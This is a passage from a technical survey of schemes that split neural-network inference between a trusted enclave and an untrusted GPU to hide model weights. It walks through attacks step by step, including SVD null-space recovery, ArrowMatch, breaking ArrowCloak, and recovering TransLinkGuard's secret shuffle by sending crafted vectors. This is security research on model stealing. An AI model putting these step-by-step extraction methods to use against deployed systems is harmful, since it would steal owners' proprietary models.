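In a real system, the exposed matrix is only approximate. Jain and colleagues write the SVD with vectors of non-negative integers, but an integer vector of unit length has only one nonzero entry, so almost no matrix has such a decomposition. The owner has to compute the SVD in real numbers and then round the exposed part. After rounding, the exposed matrix maps the secret directions to small vectors instead of exactly to zero, so the attacker has to look for them among the directions with the smallest singular values.

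How well this works depends on the precision. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix whose entries resemble independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.02, single-precision rounding errors are thousands of times smaller than even the weakest genuine component, so the null spaces remain easy to identify. If the same matrix is stored with 16 fractional bits, about 99% of each secret vector (by squared length) lies in a space of fewer than 60 dimensions that the attacker can compute. With 8 fractional bits, this space grows to about 1,500 dimensions and the number of unknowns to about 150,000, still well below 407,100. Trained matrices aren't random, so the figures for a real model would differ.

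The owner can also remove the null spaces deliberately by choosing a random $k$ by $k$ matrix $N$, adding $PNQ^T$ to the exposed part and subtracting it from the secret part. The secret part still consists of $k$ components, so the trusted party does no extra work, and the exposed matrix no longer maps any nonzero vector to zero. This hides the simplest clue but doesn't prove that the partition is safe, because the secret directions are still among the exposed matrix's singular vectors and a thief might find another way to pick them out.

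### Fewer unknowns are not yet an attack

An attacker who knows the null spaces exactly still has to find $M$. In the SLIP latency estimate, this means finding 70 square matrices with 2,500 unknowns each, or 175,000 unknowns instead of 28.5 million. That is less than twice the size of the 100,480-parameter network that Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov copied through queries. But their network had a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons, while these unknowns are spread over ten transformer blocks. If the masks work, the attacker sees only the model's final output, which depends on all 175,000 unknowns in a complicated way.

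The obvious attack is to keep every $P$ and $Q$ fixed and train only the small matrices $M$ on the real model's answers. Training might quickly find the right values, or it might get stuck far from them. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it would be a much harder test of SLIP's partition than fine-tuning with LoRA on public data.

The null spaces do lead directly to an attack if the untrusted party sees a split layer's input and output, as it can in the 2024 procedure when the neighbouring layers aren't split. Let $a$ be the layer's input and $y$ its result before the nonlinear function. The attacker then computes

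$$P^{T}(y - W^D a) = M\,(Q^{T} a),$$

which gives 50 linear equations for $M$ from each token. Fifty tokens with independent values of $Q^T a$ are enough to recover all of $M$, compared with at least 4,096 tokens for an attacker who ignores the null spaces. Two prompts of 32 tokens could therefore be enough. ReLU makes little difference here, because the roughly 2,000 entries that stay positive are far more than the attacker needs to work out the 50 numbers in $M(Q^T a)$.

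The most similar published attacks target low-rank masks that the owner adds to the weights. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) also uses an SVD to find the hidden directions, but its attack requires the public model from which the owner trained the secret one. An added mask appears among the strongest components of the exposed matrix, while SLIP's missing components leave a gap among the weakest.

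### A split that reveals nothing

One partition is easy to prove safe. In a finite field, the owner can draw every entry of $W^D$ uniformly at random and set $W^C = W - W^D$. For the row $(7, 3)$ modulo 101 from the masking example, the owner might draw the exposed row $(58, 90)$, which makes the secret row $(50, 14)$. Every exposed row is equally likely whatever the real weights are, so the exposed row contains no information about them.

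This partition meets the definition of safety without any assumptions. A thief with only black-box access can draw a random matrix and run on it the algorithm that a thief who sees the exposed weights would use. The algorithm works equally well because the real exposed matrix is just as random. The argument also holds if the limit on the thief is a number of operations or dollars instead of polynomial time, since drawing random numbers adds little to either.

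The secret part is now a full-size matrix with no structure that makes multiplication easier. The trusted party must do as many multiplications as it would for the undivided layer, so it could run the whole layer itself. Zhou and colleagues call dense random masks on weights self-defeating for this reason.

No way of splitting $W$ can combine perfect secrecy with a small secret part. The secret and exposed parts together determine $W$, so if the exposed part contains no information about $W$, the secret part must contain at least as much information as $W$ does. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that perfectly secure encryption similarly needs a key as long as the message. SLIP's secret part has about 410,000 numbers per matrix, which can't perfectly hide 16.8 million weights unless the weights contain far less information than 16.8 million independent numbers would.

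An owner who wants to keep only a small part of the model secret can let the exposed weights reveal some information and hope that it is useless to a thief, as SLIP does. Alternatively, the owner can make the exposed weights look random to anyone with limited computing power. *Sublinear-Overhead Secure Linear Algebra on a Dishonest Server* (Braverman and Newman, 2025) does this by exposing $A + A'$, where $A$ is the private matrix and $A'$ is a mask that looks random to others but that the owner can multiply by quickly. The method's security depends on the assumption that certain noisy linear equations are hard to tell apart from random numbers.

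## Recovering secret weights with the help of public models

A thief often has a good approximation of the secret weights before looking at the exposed ones. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most owners fine-tune a public model, meaning they train it further on their own data. The thief can download the same public model. Fine-tuning changes the weights little, because the new model relies on the general abilities of the old one. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) treated each neuron's weights as a vector and measured how far fine-tuning turned it in three transformers. The average was about two degrees, whereas the vectors of two different neurons are typically almost at right angles.

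A public model also helps against SLIP's SVD split. When the owner of the two-by-two example hid one component, the attacker lacked only the number 50. Suppose the owner had fine-tuned that matrix from a public one with rows $(35, 3)$ and $(22, 36)$. The attacker knows $u_1$ and $v_1$, so they can compute the estimate $u_1^T W_{\text{pub}}\, v_1 = 49.24$ without any queries. With $k$ hidden components, $P^T W_{\text{pub}}\, Q$ estimates all $k^2$ missing numbers, and the only error comes from fine-tuning. The thief in Refael and colleagues' repair experiment had no related public model to start from, and a thief would also lack one if the owner had trained the model from scratch.

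### Filling in the secret part

In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested how much public models help an attacker against designs that divide a network between an enclave and a GPU. They reviewed 15 designs and set aside five, including Slalom, which doesn't hide the weights. They sorted the other ten into five groups by what the enclave keeps and attacked one design from each group.

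Their main targets were 12 image classifiers: AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16, each trained on four datasets (CIFAR10, CIFAR100, STL10 and UTKFace). The attacker sees only the winning label and can make few queries, fewer than 1% of the number of training images. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker downloads a public model with the same architecture.
2. The attacker overwrites its weights with the exposed ones, so that only the secret part still has public values.
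3. The attacker trains this model briefly on the labels that the real model returns.
4. The attacker uses the finished copy for membership inference, which means working out whether a given image was in the private training data. A second classifier decides this from the copy's confidence scores.

Zhang and colleagues compared the results with those of an attacker who has only black-box access and the public model. In the table, 1.00 means that the exposed weights gave no advantage.

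| Design | What the enclave keeps | Stealing accuracy | Membership inference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 4.28 | 1.39 |
| ShadowNet | Nonlinear layers, while the GPU gets disguised weights | 4.28 | 1.39 |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 4.03 | 1.34 |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 3.92 | 1.28 |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights and the ReLU layers | 3.91 | 1.25 |
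| SOTER | A random 20% of layers | 3.76 | 1.16 |
| Whole model in the enclave | Everything | 1.00 | 1.00 |

None of the five designs came close to black-box protection. For ResNet18 on CIFAR100, a black-box copy was right about 15% of the time. Exposing everything but the last layer raised this to 70%, and exposing the whole model raised it to 82%. Membership inference was right about 69% of the time, which is 1.39 times the 50% expected from random guessing.

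The multiples for stealing are large partly because the attacker had few queries. On UTKFace, where black-box copies were right nearly half the time, exposing the whole model only about doubled the accuracy. An attacker with more queries could make a better black-box copy, which would shrink the multiples. But exposing weights is still a serious leak if it saves the attacker most of those queries.

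Keeping more of the model in the enclave makes it harder to steal, but defeats the purpose of the split. To bring stealing down to the black-box level, the enclave had to do 82% to 95% of the computation on average, depending on the design. The amount was hard to predict. When the enclave kept the last layers of AlexNet, it had to do all the computation for CIFAR10 but only 39% for STL10. An owner would have to run the attacks on each new model to find a safe setting, and a stronger attack could make that setting unsafe.

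### TEESlice keeps private data out of the exposed weights

Zhang and colleagues blame the order in which owners work. Owners fine-tune the whole network on private data and then divide it, but by then every layer may contain private information. The remedy they propose, TEESlice, reverses the order:

1. The owner takes a public network as a backbone and freezes its weights. In the main experiments this was ResNet18.
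2. The owner adds small private layers, called slices, that connect nearby backbone layers.
3. The owner trains the slices on private data, together with a number for each slice that controls how much it contributes.
4. The owner removes the slices that contribute least, retrains the others, and repeats this as long as accuracy stays within 1% of an ordinary fine-tuned model's.

The GPU then runs the backbone's linear layers, and the enclave runs the slices and the nonlinear functions. Although the backbone is public, the enclave masks the activations as in Slalom, because unmasked activations would reveal the slices' inputs and outputs.

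This partition is almost safe by design, because the exposed weights are public and a thief with only black-box access can download them too. The arrangement of the slices could leak information, since it depends on the private data. Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker this arrangement, and membership inference was still no better than guessing. Stolen copies were on average 1.23 times as accurate as black-box copies. No private weights were exposed, so this difference probably comes from the different architectures of the two kinds of copy. In tests with up to 30,000 queries, Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between TEESlice and black-box protection.

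The enclave did 4.95% of the computation on average, ranging from 0.34% for VGG16 on CIFAR10 to 12.48% for AlexNet on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100. The AlexNet figure exceeds the 10% limit that Jain and colleagues suggest. On a desktop computer with SGX, TEESlice processed 41 to 86 images per second, compared with fewer than 8 for an enclave running the whole model and 103 to 495 for an unprotected GPU. The GPU accounted for only 3% of TEESlice's running time, and most of the rest was spent computing the slices and moving data in and out of the enclave.

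Zhang and colleagues' claim that TEESlice loses no accuracy holds only for average benchmark scores. They report an average relative loss of 0.34%, excluding AlexNet, whose replacement has a stronger backbone. In individual tests, accuracy rose from 91.6% to 93.1% for VGG16 on CIFAR10 but fell from 79.9% to 76.8% for ResNet18 on CIFAR100, well beyond the 1% tolerance.

TEESlice replaces the original model with a different network, so it is not lossless in the stricter sense of returning the original model's output. An owner who has already tested and approved a model would have to test the new one too. If the owner instead trains the sliced network from the start, that network can be treated as the original, and the only change comes from rounding to integers.

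In language models, LoRA's low-rank additions can serve as the slices, with the public model on the GPU and the additions in the enclave. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) evaluate this approach in *TEESlice*, an extended version of the work. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AegisGuard*, object that protecting every addition causes too much communication between the enclave and the rest of the machine. They protect only the additions that matter most to a thief and move the others to the GPU. This saves time, but the owner must again judge which private weights are harmless to expose.

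TEESlice protects only what fine-tuning adds to a public model. A company that trained its own base model has no public backbone to run on the untrusted machine, and exposing its base model there would give away most of what it wants to protect.

### Shuffling and scaling the weights

Weight obfuscation doesn't require a new model. The owner disguises the existing weights in such a way that the GPU can still multiply by them. Most schemes shuffle the rows of a weight matrix, multiply them by secret numbers, or do both:

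$$W_{\text{obf}} = \Pi D W.$$

The diagonal matrix $D$ contains one secret factor for each row, and $\Pi$ shuffles the rows. The GPU returns $W_{\text{obf}}\,a$. The enclave puts the results back in order and divides each by its factor, which takes $m$ divisions instead of the $mn$ multiplications in the full product.

For example, suppose the private rows are $(31, 40)$ and $(40, -9)$. The owner multiplies the first by 2 and the second by 0.5, then swaps them. The GPU receives $(20, -4.5)$ and $(62, 80)$, which do not resemble the original rows.

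But neither operation changes a row's direction. Wang and colleagues' attack, ArrowMatch, uses this together with the small effect of fine-tuning. Suppose the public model has the rows $(30, 40)$ and $(40, -10)$:

1. The attacker compares the direction of each exposed row with every public row. The cosine of the angle between $(62, 80)$ and $(30, 40)$ is 0.9999, while for $(62, 80)$ and $(40, -10)$ it is 0.40. The exposed row $(62, 80)$ must therefore be the first private row.
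2. The public row has length 50 and the exposed row has length 101.2, so the attacker multiplies the exposed row by $50/101.2$ and gets $(30.6, 39.5)$. This has the exact direction of the private row $(31, 40)$ and is only 1.2% too short.
3. After doing this for all rows, the attacker trains the model briefly on a few labelled examples to correct the lengths.

Wang and colleagues attacked five schemes (SOTER, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, Tempo and ShadowNet) on BERT, two sizes of GPT-2 and the image model ViT. The stolen copies were 1.67 times as accurate as black-box copies, compared with 1.70 for a fully exposed model. In the models where they checked the matching, the attack restored at least 99.98% of the rows to their correct positions.

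The schemes had looked secure because earlier tests used a weaker attack, which trained a copy starting directly from the disguised weights. When Wang and colleagues repeated that attack, their copies were only 0.64 times as accurate as black-box copies. The disguised weights were a worse starting point than the public model, but that is little evidence of security against an attacker who first removes the disguise.

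TSQP trains the private model away from the public one to prevent matching. The training could not move it far without losing accuracy, and ArrowMatch still reached 1.64. GroupCover does hide directions, by mixing rows together, but to undo the mixing the enclave has to do a fixed fraction of the full matrix product, which is a lot of work for a slow processor.

### ArrowCloak and the attack that broke it

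Wang and colleagues' own defence, ArrowCloak, changes directions at little cost. It adds a different multiple of one secret vector $v$ to each row before shuffling:

$$\tilde w_i = p_i w_i + q_i v.$$

The vector $v$ is a random combination of the private rows, and $p_i$ and $q_i$ are secret numbers. The enclave computes the single product $v \cdot a$, subtracts $q_i(v \cdot a)$ from each result, then divides by $p_i$. With this masking, ArrowMatch's copies were only 1.10 times as accurate as black-box copies. ArrowCloak was on average 2.8 times as fast as running the whole model in the enclave.

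Wang and colleagues also argue that recovering the weights is as hard as learning with errors (LWE), a well-studied problem of solving linear equations that contain small random errors. Liu and colleagues show in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that this argument runs in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues rewrite the task of breaking ArrowCloak as a set of noisy equations, which would show at most that anyone who can solve LWE can break ArrowCloak. A security proof must show the converse, that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can solve LWE.

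The equations aren't LWE equations either. LWE needs uniformly random coefficients and independent errors, but in ArrowCloak both depend on the private weights. Rounding them to integers also scales the two sides of each equation differently.

A flawed proof doesn't make a scheme insecure, but Liu and colleagues also broke ArrowCloak in practice. Their attack uses the fact that every row contains a multiple of the same vector:

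1. The attacker subtracts the average row from the exposed matrix and computes an SVD. The strongest component points along $v$, because $v$ is a sum of many rows and much longer than any of them. In the layers that Liu and colleagues measured, the estimated direction was off by at most 0.032 degrees.
2. The attacker removes this direction from both the exposed and the public rows.
3. The attacker matches the remaining directions, as in ArrowMatch, but requires each public row to have exactly one partner.
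4. For each pair, the attacker estimates $p_i$ and the multiple of $v$, then subtracts the mask.

The attack recovered at least 99.92% of the matches in six models without any queries. On BERT it took less than 12 seconds. The three stolen classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs.

Adding more secret vectors weakens the attack but gives the enclave more work. Liu and colleagues tested this on a version of BERT that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. With 64 secret vectors, the stolen copy still agreed with the original on 95.5% of inputs. With 512, agreement fell to 48%, no better than guessing. But removing a mask made from 512 vectors takes the enclave about as much arithmetic as computing all the protected matrix products itself.

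### Low-rank masks in LoRO

*LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) adds a low-rank mask to each weight matrix. Removing fully random masks could make inference a hundred times slower, and for a model with 7 billion parameters the masks could take up several gigabytes, far more than a small device's enclave can hold. LoRO therefore builds each mask from two thin matrices and reuses a few of these across all the layers.

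Xiong and colleagues tested LoRO with their own attack, which also uses the public model. Stolen copies were 0.94 times as accurate as black-box copies, compared with at least 3.37 for earlier schemes. LoRO took 1.49 times as long as unprotected inference, while running everything in the enclave took 112 times as long. LoRO needs no retraining, and they report no loss of accuracy.

That result doesn't rule out attacks designed for low-rank masks. Write the private weights as $W_{\text{pub}} + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the change from fine-tuning, and let $M$ be the mask. If the owner exposes $W + M$ without any further disguise, the attacker can subtract the public weights and get

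$$(W + M) - W_{\text{pub}} = M + \Delta.$$

If the mask is much larger than the change from fine-tuning, an SVD will clearly show the mask's few directions, and the attacker can remove them much as Liu and colleagues did. Reusing the same thin matrices in many layers would give the attacker more data for finding them.

One low-rank mask avoids this problem. If the owner fine-tuned with LoRA, $\Delta$ has low rank, so the owner can choose $M = -\Delta$. The exposed matrix is then the public one, so exposing it reveals nothing, and the enclave only has to add back $\Delta a$. This is the same split as TEESlice with LoRA, and the enclave does no more work than it would with a random mask of the same rank.

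Zhou and colleagues look for weaknesses in these schemes more systematically. They describe the common disguises in a single algebraic form and derive an attack on the whole family. They propose two new operations meant to close the leaks that the attack uses.

### What Amulet proves

All these schemes need the enclave at every layer. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, need it only at the start and end of each query, and claim an information-theoretic proof that the disguised weights reveal nothing. Amulet multiplies the weights by secret matrices on both sides. With one row of $X$ for each token, the GPU receives

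$$\tilde X = PXA, \qquad \tilde W = A^{-1}WB,$$

and computes $\tilde X \tilde W = P(XW)B$. The inner masks cancel, and the result is already in disguise for the next layer.

ReLU gives wrong results on numbers that random matrices have mixed together, so Amulet has the GPU replace these masks with shuffles just before each ReLU. Amulet also replaces each activation with several positive multiples, which ReLU handles correctly because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cx) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for positive $c$. Afterwards the GPU restores the original kind of mask.

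Inference with Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as on an unprotected GPU, but was eight to nine times as fast as running everything in the enclave. Amulet runs the original model without retraining it. The outputs differ slightly because of floating-point rounding, but the top answer stayed the same in all of Mao and colleagues' tests.

The main theorems state that

$$I(W;\,O_1, \dots, O_t) = 0,$$

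where $W$ is the weight matrix of one layer and $O_i$ is what the attacker sees of that layer during query $i$. The quantity $I$, called mutual information, measures how much the observations reveal about the weights. The theorems allow any polynomial number of queries, with inputs of the attacker's choice. They don't mention public models. But if the observations had the same distribution whatever the weights were, a public model would not make them any more informative, just as knowing the likely activations doesn't help against a uniform one-time mask.

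The proof assumes that the masks are uniformly random invertible matrices, but no such distribution exists over the real numbers, for the same reason that no uniform mask does. Amulet instead draws the entries between $-1$ and $1$, so the exposed weights reveal something about the original ones. For example, with a single weight $w$, the GPU receives $\tilde w = wb/a$, where $a$ and $b$ are random. Doubling $w$ doubles $\tilde w$ for every choice of masks, so a large exposed value suggests a large weight.

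Mao and colleagues argue that any weight matrix could have produced the exposed one. This is false in general, because multiplying by invertible matrices preserves rank. For example, a weight matrix of zeros stays all zeros. Even if the claim were true, it wouldn't make all weight matrices equally likely.

Other leaks would remain even with ideal masks. Before ReLU, the GPU receives positive multiples of the activations in shuffled order, which reveals what fraction of the activations are negative. This contradicts the theorem that the attacker learns nothing about the inputs to nonlinear layers. For GELU, one of the multiples is exactly 1, so the true activations appear among the shuffled numbers.

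Attention leaks more. In Mao and colleagues' own equations, the masks on queries and keys cancel, and the GPU computes $\pi QK^T\pi^T$, where $\pi$ only shuffles the tokens. With a one-token prompt there is nothing to shuffle, so the GPU sees the exact attention score of each head. In the first block, an attacker who knows the token's activation vector $x$ gets the equation

$$x\,(W_q W_k^T)\,x^T = \text{score},$$

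which is linear in the entries of the secret product $W_qW_k^T$. Fine-tuning may have changed the embeddings and normalisation weights that determine $x$, but the public model gives a close estimate. Black-box access provides no such equations, and the attacker can collect one for each token in the vocabulary.

The theorems also treat each layer separately, and Mao and colleagues assert that combining layers is safe. The attention weights are a counterexample. Because a transformer adds each attention block's input to its output, both must have the same mask $N$. The GPU receives $N^{-1}W_vS$ and $S^{-1}W_oN$, where $W_o$ is the matrix that combines the attention heads' results. Multiplying the two gives

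$$N^{-1}(W_vW_o)N,$$

which has the same eigenvalues as $W_vW_o$, whatever $N$ is.

An attacker with the public model could match these eigenvalues to the public ones and then compare the eigenvectors. In the smallest GPT-2, this would leave 768 unknown scale factors instead of the 589,824 entries of $N$. The attack might not work in practice, since small changes to a matrix can alter its eigenvectors considerably.

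Mao and colleagues did not try using a public model to steal an Amulet model. They rely on their theorems and on plots showing that the disguised weights are distributed differently from the public ones. Such plots are weak evidence, since ArrowCloak's rows also pointed in almost random directions compared with the public ones, and an attack broke that scheme in seconds.

Moving to a finite field would fix the assumption about the masks, because uniformly random invertible matrices exist there and hide everything about a single weight matrix except its rank. But multiplying by random field elements destroys the distinction between positive and negative numbers, so the GPU could no longer apply ReLU to disguised values. The enclave would have to apply it instead, and the two would again have to exchange data at every layer.

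## The cost of fresh masks and the danger of reusing them

Every message needs a fresh mask $r$, and every mask needs its own cancellation term $W^D r$. Computing this term takes as many multiplications as the product that the trusted party outsources.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with 50 secret components, the trusted party does 2.4% of the full product's multiplications while the user waits. Computing the cancellation term raises its total share to 102.4%, so it would do less work by computing the whole layer alone.

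Refael and colleagues acknowledge that this preparation takes a lot of computation, and that the trusted party must keep the original matrices to do it. Jain and colleagues don't specify whether set-up time counts towards their 10% limit on the trusted party's work. If it does, the masking protocol exceeds the limit tenfold.

Bruhns and colleagues make the same point about Slalom. The enclave has to run the entire network on the masks in advance, so preparing and answering a query together take longer than running the network in the enclave. Bruhns and colleagues also found that Slalom's prototype computes the cancellation terms outside the enclave, a shortcut that its developers labelled insecure in a code comment.

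### When work in advance is acceptable

Masks shorten the wait for an answer, but they can't increase the number of answers per day. Suppose an enclave working alone needs one second to run a network, which allows 86,400 queries a day. With masks, it needs about one second of preparation per query, so the daily maximum stays about the same.

The enclave therefore needs idle time between queries. *SOTER* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that also does some of its work in advance, and recommends it for applications that run infrequently enough to leave computing power for preparation. Bruhns and colleagues point out that if queries come too fast, Slalom runs out of masks and slows down sharply. The operator also has to decide beforehand how many inputs to prepare for, and the GPU sits idle while the enclave prepares.

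A trusted data centre can prepare masks more efficiently by multiplying a weight matrix by thousands of them at once. The amount of arithmetic is the same as handling them one by one, but the processor fetches each weight from memory far less often. A single user's text can't be processed this way, because each new token depends on the one before. The owner can also prepare masks at night, when computing may be cheaper. But a cloud service with many users can process their queries together too, so an owner with steady demand may save little.

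The trusted party also has to store the results. In SLIP's simplified Llama 2, which has 224 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, each token needs 224 cancellation terms of 4,096 numbers. At four bytes per number, that is 3.7 MB per token, or 3.7 GB for an answer of 1,000 tokens. The masks take almost no space if a pseudorandom generator can recreate them from a short seed. A data centre can easily store this much, but an enclave with 128 MB could hold the terms for only about 35 tokens and would have to store the rest outside, encrypted.

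### What stored masks give away

A common shortcut is to store a small number $K$ of masks $n_1, \dots, n_K$ together with their cancellation terms. For each message, the trusted party draws random factors $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ and combines the stored vectors:

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i n_i, \qquad W^D r = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i\,(W^D n_i).$$

For a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, this takes $K(m+n)$ multiplications instead of $mn$. The masks look random, but they all lie in the small space that the stored vectors span.

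For example, suppose the only stored mask is $(1, 2, 3)$, the prime is 101, and the activations are $(4, 6, 5)$.

- If the random factor is 20, the mask is $(20, 40, 60)$ and the message is $(24, 46, 65)$. The attacker doubles the first entry and subtracts the second, which gives $2\cdot 24 - 46 = 2$.
- If the random factor is 70, the mask is $(70, 39, 8)$ and the message is $(74, 45, 13)$. The same calculation gives $2\cdot 74 - 45 = 103 \equiv 2$.

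Both results equal $2a_1 - a_2 = 2\cdot 4 - 6 = 2$, because the mask always cancels in this combination. The combination $3a_1 - a_3$, which is 7 here, leaks in the same way. The attacker therefore knows that the activations have the form $(a_1,\ 2a_1 - 2,\ 3a_1 - 7)$. If all activations are integers from 0 to 10, only three of the 1,331 possible vectors fit: $(3, 4, 2)$, $(4, 6, 5)$ and $(5, 8, 8)$.

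The attacker doesn't need to know the stored mask beforehand. Submitting the same query twice produces the same activations, so subtracting one message from the other leaves only the difference between their masks. In this example, the difference is $(50, 100, 49)$, which is 50 times $(1, 2, 3)$ modulo 101. The protocol's exact integer arithmetic helps the attacker because it reproduces the activations without rounding noise.

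In general, let $a$ have $d$ entries and let the $K$ stored masks be linearly independent. Any vector $c$ with $c\cdot n_i = 0$ for every stored mask satisfies

$$c\cdot(a + r) = c\cdot a.$$

There are $d-K$ independent vectors of this kind, so every message leaks $d-K$ linear functions of the activations. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $K = 50$, that is 4,046 functions, which leaves the attacker with 50 unknown numbers instead of 4,096. Submitting the same query 51 times is normally enough to find the space of masks.

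If the stored masks are uniformly random and the first $K$ lists of factors are linearly independent, the first $K$ messages are as secure as if each had its own one-time mask. Every later mask is a linear combination of earlier ones, so this protection ends after $K$ messages.

### Why designers are tempted

*TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) shuffles a language model's weights so that they give correct results only if the activations arrive in the matching order. An enclave puts the activations in that order for every transformer block.

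In each block's feed-forward part, the enclave receives activations from the GPU, adds a mask and shuffles them. Without the mask, the GPU could compare the activations before and after the shuffle and work out the order. The GPU multiplies the masked, shuffled activations by a weight matrix. The enclave then uses a cancellation term to remove the mask's effect and puts the numbers in the order that the next block needs.

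*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, by Abhishek Saini, Haolin Jiang and Hang Liu (2026), compares two ways of getting this term. The enclave can either compute it from scratch while the query runs or combine stored masks. They tested both with LLaMA-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on a processor with SGX. The memory and per-layer times below are for ten stored masks.

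| | New masks during the query | Stored masks |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave memory per layer | 224 MB | 0.7 MB |
| Time per layer for one cancellation term | 70 ms | 0.23 ms |
| Time to first token with a 128-token prompt | 187 s | 3.61 s |
| Tokens per second with eight prompts at once | 0.5 | 18.6 |

The first method needs so much memory because the enclave has to load the whole weight matrix, which has 14,336 by 4,096 entries. Early SGX enclaves had about 128 MB of memory, and ARM's TrustZone typically has 16 to 64 MB. In the 405-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, the corresponding matrix takes up 3.25 GB. Newer server enclaves have enough memory for large models, but their processors still take a long time to do the multiplication.

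These figures don't account for preparing fresh terms in idle time. At 70 milliseconds per layer, the 32 layers take 2.24 seconds per token, so an enclave can prepare terms for about 38,600 tokens over an idle day. That might be enough for one person's laptop, but not for a busy server. Saini and colleagues also ran the enclave code on a single processor thread, so a better implementation could narrow the 52-fold gap in waiting time.

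### Recovering a secret shuffle

Saini and colleagues argue that systems like TransLinkGuard would need stored masks to run large models quickly. They attacked their own simulation of such a system, with ten stored masks per layer. The attacker controls the GPU and can send the enclave any vector in place of real activations:

1. The attacker sends a vector of zeros. The reply is a shuffled mask and nothing else. Eleven or twelve such replies are enough to find the space that contains all the shuffled masks.
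2. The attacker works out which linear functions turn every mask in this space into zero.
3. The attacker sends $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$ and applies these functions to the reply. This removes the mask and reveals where the enclave moved the 1.
4. The attacker repeats step 3 for every other position and so recovers the whole shuffle.

With three positions and shuffled masks that are multiples of $(1, 2, 3)$, the attacker would compute $2y_1 - y_2$ and $3y_1 - y_3$ from the reply $y$. The results are 2 and 3 if the 1 moved to the first position, $-1$ and 0 if it moved to the second, and 0 and $-1$ if it moved to the third.

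Knowing the shuffle, the attacker can put the rows of the weight matrix back in order. The same method, applied to the enclave's next step, gives the order for the following layer, and the attacker continues through the model. Saini and colleagues measured how long it takes to recover one layer's shuffle:

| Model | Activations per vector | Messages to the enclave | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
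| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,336 | 14,346 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 21,514 | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,672 | 28,682 | 25.4 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,248 | 53,258 | 100.7 minutes |

At this rate, the 32 layers of the smallest model would take a little over three hours. The copy is exact, so it scored the same 82.34% as the original on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. It ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it didn't need the enclave. Earlier attacks compared the shuffled weights with a public model, but this one also works if the owner trained the model from scratch.

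Saini and colleagues tried two simple defences. In one, the enclave combined a random selection of the stored masks each time instead of all of them. The combined masks still lay in the same space, so the attacker only needed more samples to find it. In the other, the enclave stored more masks, which made the attack take proportionally longer but didn't stop it. Memory also limits this defence, since an enclave with 128 MB can hold at most about 56 masks per layer for LLaMA-3 8B.

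An enclave could slow down or end a session when it detects suspicious messages, such as repeated zeros. Saini and colleagues point out that this would make their attack harder but would not fix the flaw. An attacker could also find the space of masks by repeating an ordinary prompt, which looks much less suspicious than sending zeros.

### Challenges that an attacker can recognise

The same shortcut weakens a method for detecting false answers from the GPU. In SOTER, the enclave stores ten random input vectors and their correct outputs for each operation it hands to the GPU. Whenever the enclave sends activations to the GPU, it also sends a challenge, a random combination of the stored inputs. The operation is linear, so the enclave can combine the stored outputs in the same way and compare the result with the GPU's answer.

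This takes only about a tenth of the total running time in the six networks Shen and colleagues tested. Completely new challenges would take much longer to prepare, because the enclave would have to run the operation itself.

The method works only if the GPU can't distinguish challenges from real activations. Shen and colleagues measured the distances between challenge vectors and found the same bell-shaped distribution as for ordinary inputs. They also simulated 10,000 attacks that changed the GPU's weights at random. SOTER detected all of them, and 99.9% within ten challenges.

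Neither test involved an attacker who looks for linear relations. If every challenge were a multiple of $(1, 2, 3)$, the attacker could recognise a challenge by checking whether $2y_1 = y_2$ and $3y_1 = y_3$, even if the distances looked ordinary.

In SOTER, the attacker must first find the space of challenges, which arrive mixed with real activations. Saini and colleagues collect two batches of vectors, each from slightly more than ten independent queries. The challenges in each batch span the same ten-dimensional space, while the real activations have nothing systematic in common, so the intersection of the two batches' spans is the space of challenges. The attacker then answers the challenges correctly and falsifies the other results.

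In the simulation, this attack always succeeded once each batch contained enough challenges. But Saini and colleagues drew the activations from a normal distribution, and real activations resemble one another more, which could make the space of challenges harder to isolate. They report that TSQP, a system for networks with low-precision weights, uses the same kind of challenge, but they tested the attack only on their simulation of SOTER.

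### The 50 noise vectors in SLIP's estimate

SLIP's latency estimate seems to rely on stored masks too. For every token and split layer, Refael and colleagues include sampling 50 noise vectors and creating a mask from them. They don't explain where these vectors come from, how the trusted party combines them or whether it reuses them.

The operation counts suggest that the trusted party combines stored vectors both to create each mask and to remove its effect. Counting additions as well as multiplications, the estimate allows 409,600 operations to create a mask for 4,096 activations, and slightly more to remove its effect and finish the layer. Multiplying 50 stored vectors by random factors and adding them up takes exactly 409,600 operations. By comparison, computing a cancellation term from scratch would take 33.6 million operations, and subtracting one prepared in advance would take only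 4,096.

This work accounts for about half of the trusted party's reported 1.5% share of the operations. Computing fresh cancellation terms for the 70 split layers and 32 tokens in the estimate would add 75 billion operations and raise the share to about 33%. At the speed that Refael and colleagues assume for the cloud GPU, the extra work would take only 13 milliseconds. But that GPU could run the whole simplified model in 43 milliseconds, while their hybrid version takes 222. The reason to split the model is therefore to save on cloud computing, and fresh masks would use up much of that saving. They would use up all of it if the owner split every layer, as Jain and colleagues' theorem requires.

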